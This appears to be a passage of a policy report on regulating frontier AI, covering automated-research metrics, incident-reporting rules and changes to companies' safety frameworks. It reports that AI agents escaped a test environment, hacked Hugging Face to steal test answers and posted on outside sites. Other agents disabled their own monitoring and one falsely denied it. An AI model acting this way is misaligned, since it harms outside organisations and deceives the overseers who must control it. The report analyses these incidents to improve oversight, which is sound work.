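OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November 2026, gives the best public example of data on automated research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

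An official could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's researchers now get finished work back from agents much more often than in spring, but still have to step in, or do without a result, more than half the time. She could also see that, from August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The 79% figure is a good reason to ask who checks what the agents report about a training run.

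The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so she could not conclude that agents do 46% of OpenAI's research. If researchers handed over half of all their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents completed 23% of the total. If they handed over nine in ten, agents completed 41%. This is why the form above includes the number of tasks as well as the success rate.

The figures also do not prove that the agents became twice as capable, because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they assign. Suppose agents succeeded at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in both months. If easy tasks made up 26% of the work in March and 72% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. The figures may also understate the improvement, because OpenAI's September post, earlier in the same series, describes researchers delegating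 longer and higher-level tasks over time.

The grading is another weakness. In the September post, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. If the new method also dropped uncertain cases, and they made up 20 of every 100, the true rate behind a reported 46% could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, so a company could roughly double its reported success rate by counting all successes instead of only those achieved without help.

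None of this measures how much faster research as a whole is going, because the slowest step limits the overall speed. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go at most twice as fast. METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's index of benchmarks at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, though other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

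Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He uses a model in which progress depends on both research labour and the computing available for experiments:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour, including agents' work, and compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. He concludes that this favours rules that restrict research compute. To settle the argument, an official would need the company's research compute and headcount for the same months as its task-completion rates, because even accurate rates aren't enough on their own.

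She would also need compute figures to judge her own restrictions. After OpenAI tightened security around Astra on 7 August, its compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Compute for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Someone who saw only the Astra figure would have thought the work had slowed sharply, when most of the compute had moved to other models.

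### Objections from the companies

The objection with the most evidence behind it is the need for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could accelerate other developers. But METR's staff had seen that evidence, so the redactions are a much stronger argument against publishing such details than against showing them to an inspector bound by confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public rough summaries, or the same facts after a delay. An assessment that relies on voluntary access can also end up covering less than planned. Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of how much computing Anthropic devoted to safety was dropped from METR's assessment midway.

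Each company also measures its use of AI differently. OpenAI publishes completion rates. Anthropic publishes levels of automation, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. For that estimate, Claude studied about 15,000 sampled tasks and a separate copy of Claude rated them. These different measures can't show which company has automated more. Both companies draw on work by Epoch AI, which has published a list of the tasks in AI research and the scale that Anthropic uses. A regulator could require both completion rates and automation levels for every task on that list. It should insist on results for each task, because agents could lead every step of one line of research even if the average is only 26%.

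She should also prefer logs to surveys. OpenAI's median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing to keep their agents, but the question was hypothetical and the answer can't be checked. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

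A company that learns how far a rival has automated its research might race to catch up. Charnock and colleagues are particularly concerned about this for figures showing a sudden shift of computing towards internal use, which they would send only to regulators or trusted outsiders. That seems right. Of the other figures, the leading companies have already published those most likely to alarm a competitor. OpenAI wants the law to require all companies to track their progress towards AI that improves itself, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes its chief scientist calling for mandatory safety rules. Publication may also help companies slow down together, since none will want to hold back without some evidence that the others are doing the same.

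Charnock and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because the law makes them publish a framework that people can later hold against them. The framework deters developers from misleading only if someone can compare it with the facts, and the company holds nearly all the facts about internal use.

### What to require

Reports on permissions, monitoring and the power to stop agents are the most likely to change a decision, which is the first of the four tests. An official can use each one to decide where to send an inspector or whom to call. Inspectors can check these reports against access settings and logs, and they mean much the same at every company. The list of internal models is just as important, since without it an official doesn't know what to ask about. The law should require all of this now for every model that does privileged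 work, whether or not the developer releases it.

Planted-flaw tests would be even more informative, but companies would soon learn to plant flaws they know they can catch. The government or an outside evaluator should therefore design the tests. Results will be comparable only if every company faces flaws of similar difficulty.

Figures on automated research do worse because, although they can be checked if the developer keeps the transcripts, they are not yet comparable, and no one knows what completion rate should trigger what response. They suit exploratory reporting, with raw results for each type of task and an expiry date. According to Pistillo and colleagues, California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report levels of automation. That would be a reasonable start if the state asks for more than an average.

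The expense of reporting looks modest. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate it in detail, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to list its models. Leading developers also already collect many of the numbers. Leaks would do more harm than the expense. A full description of the monitors would help a thief and could help a misbehaving agent that found it, so those details should go only to the government.

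## Asking for incident reports

Developers can plan most of their reports months ahead, but an incident report is due when something goes wrong, such as an intruder copying a model's weights or an agent breaking into another company's computers. Officials need to hear of such events while they can still warn people or limit the damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked a company called Hugging Face, and California's new law didn't require anyone to report it.

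### The parts of an incident rule

The drafter of an incident-reporting requirement has to decide which events count, how soon the developer must report them, what the first report contains, when updates are due and who receives them.

California's SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two count only if they cause death or bodily injury: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, which includes altering or copying them, and loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is the only one that requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

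The developer must report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the statute, which CounselStack reproduces, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event was associated with internal use. A report could meet these requirements without stating which model was involved, who was affected or whether the event was over. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

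New York's RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but since it was amended in March 2026, it has covered nearly the same four kinds of incident as California's law.

The EU's Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines by type of incident. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. One reason to require faster reports of breaches than of deaths is that a breach may still be spreading when the report arrives. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports go to the European AI Office and cover the chain of events, the harm, the response and the root cause.

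The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports, but Congress can still change the bill's definitions and deadlines.

### The Hugging Face hack

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could carry out complex cyberattacks. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable research prototype, which the company says it never meant to release. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to find out the most they could do. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where companies and researchers share AI models and data. They did this to steal the answers to the test. They also used four accounts on four other services.

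The intrusion lasted several days and involved more than 17,000 actions, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states sent to OpenAI in August. The letter says Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible. OpenAI says its security team noticed unusual activity internally, but agrees that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and begun containment when the two companies made contact.

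According to OpenAI's own technical report, described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were passing messages on an improvised board, and decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. A month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent use the board and agents reach the internet without permission.

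The reporting deadline can depend heavily on the meaning of "discover". If the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July. If discovery required OpenAI to connect its models to the hack, which it had done by 21 July, the deadline could have been as late as 5 August.

Neither date mattered, because the state concluded that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, which suggests that one company's report can prompt others to check their own systems or admit what they already know.

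### What came out later

More incidents emerged over the next two months, often because outsiders found them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about one in which its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI explained that it had treated the wiki episode as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) and the Hugging Face hack as a security incident. The hack therefore went through a standard security procedure, while OpenAI saw the wiki episode as a research finding. The law should define reportable incidents by what the model did, so that a developer can't avoid a report by giving the event to a different department.

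Independent researchers then found more traces of the agents. Fortune (2026) reported close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and tens of thousands of visits to a single page at Vanderbilt University, which left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read. None of this did much damage, but it shows that OpenAI's public account was incomplete and that outsiders with no special access could discover this.

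On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, along with six cases from the previous six months (OpenAI, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). By mid-October it had published 19 cases, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The framework is better than no reporting, but OpenAI still chooses what to publish and can change the rules at any time.

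By 26 September, OpenAI had also notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months, and that Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had found.

Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four Australian government bodies were among those notified. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

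A shorter deadline would have fixed this only if OpenAI knew about the breach in June. If the company first found it while searching old data in September, even a 24-hour deadline would have run from September. Incident rules should therefore require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. Each report should give the dates of the event, of the first alert and of when staff understood what had happened, so that officials can tell whether the developer was slow to detect the incident or to report it.

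SB 53's reporting section also doesn't require developers to tell the victim. For most of those 100 organisations, a prompt warning would have been more useful than a confidential report to a state emergency office, because they could have changed passwords and checked for damage.

### From a request to a lawsuit

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models still in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information".

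That wording would cover the Hugging Face hack, but it is too narrow. It might not cover an agent that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files, because no confidential information would have been compromised, and it wouldn't cover the wiki episode. The request also overemphasizes the stage of development. Incident reports under SB 53 must already include whether the incident involved internal use, so the law's drafters expected reports about models that the public can't use. The main obstacle in July was that nobody had been hurt.

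OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks stricter rules may help the company keep its lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for compliance. This is a fair concern about monitoring, which needs engineers and computing power, but a weak objection to reporting, which means writing a few pages when something goes wrong.

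Others demanded the facts. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the hack and of any earlier intrusion by its models. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and issued subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence).

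Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and withheld the full set of incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office and that every major AI lab faces the same problem. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change how it works and give up profits from the practices he objects to.

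Bonta's claims rest on public nuisance and unfair competition, which are much older parts of California law than SB 53. These are allegations, and a court may take years to settle them. A law requiring developers to keep an incident log would have given him a specific document to ask for and left OpenAI less room to argue about what his request covered.

### Which laws would have covered the hack

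| Rule | Closest trigger | Would it have covered the hack? |
|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Loss of control causing death or injury; deception of the developer | No, according to the state |
| **New York RAISE Act, as amended** | Nearly the same | Probably not |
| **New York RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025** | Autonomous behaviour or failed controls that show a greater risk of critical harm | Probably |
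| **EU Code of Practice** | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, within five days |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Depends on the final text | Uncertain |
| **OpenAI's proposal for SB 53** | Conduct that could compromise a third party's confidential information | Yes |

The hack injured nobody, and no one has suggested damage anywhere near a billion dollars, so three of SB 53's four triggers clearly don't apply. The fourth, deception, is more arguable. The models were in a test designed to draw out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Bonta's complaint alleges that the models tried to deceive monitors about their misbehaviour, which is close to the statute's language. But the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which is debatable.

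A later case fits the deception trigger better. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. ABC News adds that one agent falsely denied having done so (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

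New York's result is the most frustrating. The version its legislature passed in 2025 covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendment of March 2026, four months before the hack, replaced this with California's approach.

The EU's rules have two weak points. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, which would include GPT-5.6 Sol but perhaps not a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell. The Act also defines a serious incident by its results, such as harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights, and a company could argue that a theft of test answers caused none of these. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cyber breaches, which suggests that companies would be expected to report such a theft anyway.

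If Congress copied California's definition into the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would miss the same event. Subramanyam's push for language on containing AI systems, which began a month after the hack, could prevent that.

### Waiting for harm

A reporting trigger based on harm has a weakness, because whether a failure causes harm often depends on luck. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test. If a hospital had held those answers, the same failure of containment might have killed people. Legislators still have good reasons to base a trigger on harm. A death or a billion-dollar loss is plainly important, officials can agree that it happened, and such a rule will produce few reports.

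Bonta's complaint puts the number of times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing at more than 80, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. Suppose that each of 80 such events independently had a 0.5% chance of killing someone. The chance that none of them did would be:

0.995^80 ≈ 0.67

So there would be a 67% chance that a trigger based on deaths produced no reports, even though the company should have expected about one death in every 200 events. An official who took the lack of reports as good news would be making a serious mistake.

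A trigger based on events avoids this problem because it depends only on whether something specific happened, such as a model entering a system without the system owner's permission. Inspectors can check that against logs, and the developer doesn't have to estimate the risk first. The original RAISE Act mixed the two approaches. It listed events but also required evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, so a developer could still decide that an embarrassing event wasn't evidence of such a risk.

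The drawback is more reports, many of them dull. Any list of events will also go out of date as models learn to do new things, so an agency should be able to add to it by regulation.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which something went wrong that could have caused serious harm but did not. The term is narrower than "hazard", which also covers cases where nothing has gone wrong. For example, OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes a warning about possible data leaks as a hazard because harm was plausible but nobody had reported any.

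The alert of 27 June was a near miss. Under a rule that gave developers 72 hours to report agents getting around their limits, OpenAI would have had to file by 30 June, before the July hack. An official might not have done much with the report, since OpenAI's own staff, who knew the system far better, had looked at the same activity and let the evaluation continue. But she could have asked about the earlier sightings in May and warned other developers to check their test environments.

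Airlines have had an incident reporting system for fifty years. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ridge. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

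The Federal Aviation Administration responded by setting up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA agrees not to penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and at least two analysts read each one. When they spot a hazard, they alert the people who can fix it.

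Anonymity will protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. Thousands of pilots could have filed any given report, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of an unusual incident will often identify the company even without its name. Promises about how officials may use a report therefore matter more than anonymity. A developer also has more to lose than a pilot does, including customers and investors, and its lawyers will warn it of that risk.

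Aviation combines voluntary reports with compulsory ones. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a flight control failure or an in-flight fire, even if everyone lands safely. AI rules could likewise require reports of a short list of events and provide a confidential channel for everything else. Both companies and individual engineers should be able to use that channel, since an engineer may consider an event more serious than her employer does.

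### What cyber-incident rules show

Companies under-report hacks when they can. In 2022, the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of Hive, a criminal group that locked victims' computers and demanded ransoms. The bureau could then compare the true list of victims with its own files, which is rarely possible, and found that only about a fifth had reported the attack to law enforcement. If AI developers reported incidents at the same rate, an agency that received ten reports would be hearing about only ten of roughly fifty incidents.

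Congress passed a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, so they can't delay a report until their investigation is complete. The law also requires the responsible agency to publish anonymized findings every quarter. California will publish a summary of its incident reports once a year, starting in 2027, which is slow for a technology that can change a lot in three months.

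Another American rule shows how a vague trigger leads to too many reports. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Several cautious companies also reported incidents under this rule that they hadn't judged material. In May 2024, an SEC official asked companies to disclose such incidents under a different heading, so that investors could tell which ones were material.

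AI regulators would oversee few companies, so any overload would more likely come from the number of events each company reports. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week. If each counted as a near miss, Anthropic alone would produce over five million reports a year, about fifty times as many as NASA receives. But if companies had to promptly report only events that a person had confirmed, and each of five companies had a hundred of these in a summer, officials would get 500 short reports, few enough for a small team to read them all.

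### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model anywhere, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't get the copy back. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then the thief may have had the model for a year, and investigators may struggle to prove which model he used.

Developers should therefore have to report theft of a model's weights even if it has caused no harm. The EU's Code comes close, since it counts copying weights out of a company as a cybersecurity breach, and developers must report serious breaches within five days. A shorter deadline would be better, because a report can help police trace the thief, cloud companies watch for the stolen model, and other developers fix the same weakness in their own defences, all of which get harder each day. No report will arrive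 in time to stop the copying, since a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fills one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in a little over two hours.

The reporting period should start when the developer has good reason to suspect a theft, because proof may take weeks. Some reports will be false alarms, and developers will be more willing to file early if they can withdraw those reports without penalty. The same rule should apply when a developer has good reason to suspect that a model has copied its own weights out of the company.

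### Why a count needs a denominator

By November, the public knew of 19 cases, more than 80 losses of control and more than 100 notified organisations, all involving OpenAI. These figures count different things, and none shows how many times agents ran without trouble. Eighty incidents in ten thousand runs would mean that OpenAI had little control of its agents, while the same number in a hundred million would mean that incidents were rare, though the problem would still be serious if the worst cases resembled the Hugging Face incident.

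Suppose company A reports 80 incidents in 40 million agent runs and company B reports ten in one million. A's reported rate is two per million runs and B's is ten. If A's monitors catch 80% of incidents and B's catch 20%, A actually had 100 incidents, or 2.5 per million runs, and B had 50, or 50 per million. B's agents therefore cause incidents at twenty times the rate of A's, even though A reported eight times as many.

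An incident report should therefore include the number of agent runs in the same period, and preferably the hours agents spent with access to the internet, where they can do the most harm to outsiders. Tests with planted flaws can provide a rough catch rate. Even with both figures, officials should be cautious about ranking companies. NASA warns users of its aviation data that voluntary reports can't show how often an event happens, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

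A rising count can even be a good sign. OpenAI found many of its incidents because it went back and searched for them. If regulators or journalists punish a company for its total, the easiest way for the company to lower that total is to stop searching.

### What an incident rule should require

Incident reports do better than almost any other item on the test of changing a decision. An official can respond to one by warning the victims, calling other developers or sending an inspector, and she can do this even in a state where she has no power to restrict a model. A rule along these lines would have covered all the main cases of 2026:

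| Event | First report due | Who should hear besides the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger to life, or an attack still under way** | 24 hours | Emergency or cybersecurity agencies; those at risk |
| **Good reason to suspect that someone, or the model, has copied the weights** | 24 hours | Law enforcement and cybersecurity agencies |
| **A model enters an outsider's system or uses an account without permission** | 72 hours | The system's owner |
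| **A model leaves its test environment, disables monitoring or posts on outside sites without instruction** | 72 hours | Other developers, if they may have the same weakness |
| **An attempt at any of these that the company's controls stopped** | Quarterly log, with totals and agent runs | Nobody |

The triggers depend on what a model did, not on whether it broke the developer's own restrictions. Otherwise a developer could avoid a report by setting few of them, and OpenAI has admitted that some of its models lacked the ideal restrictions on internet access. The 72-hour clock should start when a person confirms the event, or a few days after the first alert if nobody has looked at it by then.

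A first report should briefly state which model was involved, the dates, who was affected, whether the event is over and what the company has done so far. Developers should update the report every four weeks, as in the EU, and finish with an account of the cause. They should notify the victim at the same time as the regulator.

Inspectors can check these reports against system logs, which developers should have to keep for several years. Missing reports are much harder to detect, but many incidents leave a victim or a public trace, which gives officials some help that they lack for other items. Hugging Face noticed the hack by itself, and researchers found the agents' messages on public websites. SB 53 already lets members of the public file reports, but it only permits the state to review them. A drafter should make review mandatory by changing "may" to "shall".

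Fixed triggers make individual reports comparable, but incident totals are still a poor way to compare companies, even when expressed as rates. Filing reports costs little. Searching for incidents costs more, judging by OpenAI's 50 petabytes of data, but a company that runs thousands of agents should be paying for that anyway. A leaked report could do real damage if it describes an unfixed weakness, so technical details should go only to the agencies and companies that need them to fix it.

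## Reading published safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer explains how it will prevent the worst outcomes, whereas an incident report covers what the developer did after something went wrong.

### What a framework contains

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Most follow the same plan. The developer names a few dangers, usually biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. For each danger it describes a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model seriously dangerous. The developer promises to test for that ability, to add safeguards if the model has it, and to stop if the safeguards aren't good enough.

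A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises to apply security controls to such a model during development and to add further safeguards before release. An internal safety group approves the scenarios on which the thresholds are based.

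All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, and eleven describe how they protect the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it, and without that, testing can miss that a model has crossed a threshold.

These counts show whether a framework mentions a topic, but a framework can mention a topic while committing the company to very little. xAI gives numerical thresholds, but says only that it "may utilize" them. OpenAI firmly promises not to release a High model until its risks are "sufficiently minimized", but gives no number. An outsider would struggle to tell whether either company had broken its commitments.

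The counts also go out of date. Anthropic was one of the eight with conditions for halting development, but it removed its unilateral commitments to pause when it issued version 3.0 of its framework in 2026.

### A promise with a penalty

An inspector can confirm that a safety framework exists, but she learns nothing about the model from that. The core of a framework is a set of conditional promises of the form "if our tests show X, we will do Y", with thresholds that draw on forecasts of which abilities would lead to harm. The company can't break such a promise until the condition is met, and it usually runs the test that determines whether that has happened.

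SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework as well as publish it. The state only has to prove that the company broke its framework, not that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt. The requirement could therefore cover conduct that California's incident rule misses. For example, if a company promised to keep its hacking tests off the internet and then didn't, the state could fine it even if nobody was injured. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

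The law's weakness is that it lets developers write their own standards and rewards vague promises, which are harder to break. Compliance is also hard for outsiders to check. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, points out that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers are probably the best of these sources. Kodama and Chen explain that the law protects California employees who tell a government agency that their employer has broken its published framework.

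The developer can also rewrite the standard. SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and a justification. Read literally, the law lets a company loosen its framework, release a model under the new terms the next day and publish those terms four weeks later. Under a better rule, a change would take effect only after the company had published it.

### How frameworks change

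In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much of this rewriting companies disclose. He collected every public version he could retrieve of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company published to explain its revisions. For the seven developers with at least two versions, he traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions, matching each one in the old text with its counterpart in the new.

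A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. Changing "will" to "may" counted, but rewording that kept the obligation equally strong didn't. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

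Eight of the twelve revisions came with an explanation:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
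| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| **Total** | **392** | **140 (36%)** | **134 (34%)** | **118 (30%)** |

"Partly announced" means that the company named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without saying how it had changed. Zhu counts both these changes and unmentioned ones as silent in the headline figure of 64%. xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them.

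Excluding new commitments, 230 of 306 material changes weakened a promise, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies did not fully announce 70% of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write these explanations may simply be proudest of the new parts.

Some of the unmentioned changes are important. OpenAI's list of twelve changes left out a new footnote, under which a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety measures. Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It replaced this with speeding up research from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An official could compare an estimate like METR's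 1.97 for Anthropic with the old threshold and at least start an argument, but the new wording has no figure to compare it with.

The study has a serious limitation, which Zhu acknowledges. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and no other person coded the changes. The coders often disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and Zhu moved 84 changes from "silent" to "partly announced" after rechecking the disputed cases. They agreed much more often on whether the company had mentioned a change at all (94% of the time in one sample), so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. But the 30% falls to 20% if one counts whole sections instead of single commitments.

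SB 53's requirement that developers justify changes doesn't seem to have reduced silent changes. By the stricter measure, 60% of changes were silent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. However, a company can justify a revision at length without listing what it changed, as Anthropic roughly did with version 3.0.

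Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a framework and say whether it makes an obligation stricter or weaker. A redline, a copy with all the edits marked, would supply most of this information, and software can produce one in seconds. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu checked one of these redlines and found that it marked all five material changes, while the accompanying prose didn't fully identify two of them. But a redline also marks every trivial edit and doesn't show the direction of a change, so officials need the list as well.

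She also needs to know which text applied on a given day. Developers replaced nine files but kept the same web address or version number, and two of the replacements contained material changes. The agency should keep its own dated copy of every version.

### Has anyone broken a framework?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of doing so at least twice since SB 53 took effect. OpenAI denies it, and neither accusation had led to a public ruling by early December 2026.

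The February case concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the watchdog's allegation that OpenAI released the model without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that the company's framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the model's safety report. OpenAI concluded from its tests and its experts' judgment that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, although it admitted having no definitive way to measure it.

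An inspection couldn't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what OpenAI promised. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Whichever side is right, OpenAI published its clarification with the model the clause was supposed to govern. If companies can wait until a model's release to clarify the rules it falls under, a framework will rarely bind them when it matters.

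The September accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the framework commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas: cyber offence, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, and none of their system cards mentions a tier. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models under its older Preparedness Framework, but that framework doesn't cover loss of control, which is what happened at Hugging Face.

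OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, and whether that would be enough depends on the exact wording. An inspector could check whether the tiers exist by asking for the records and their dates.

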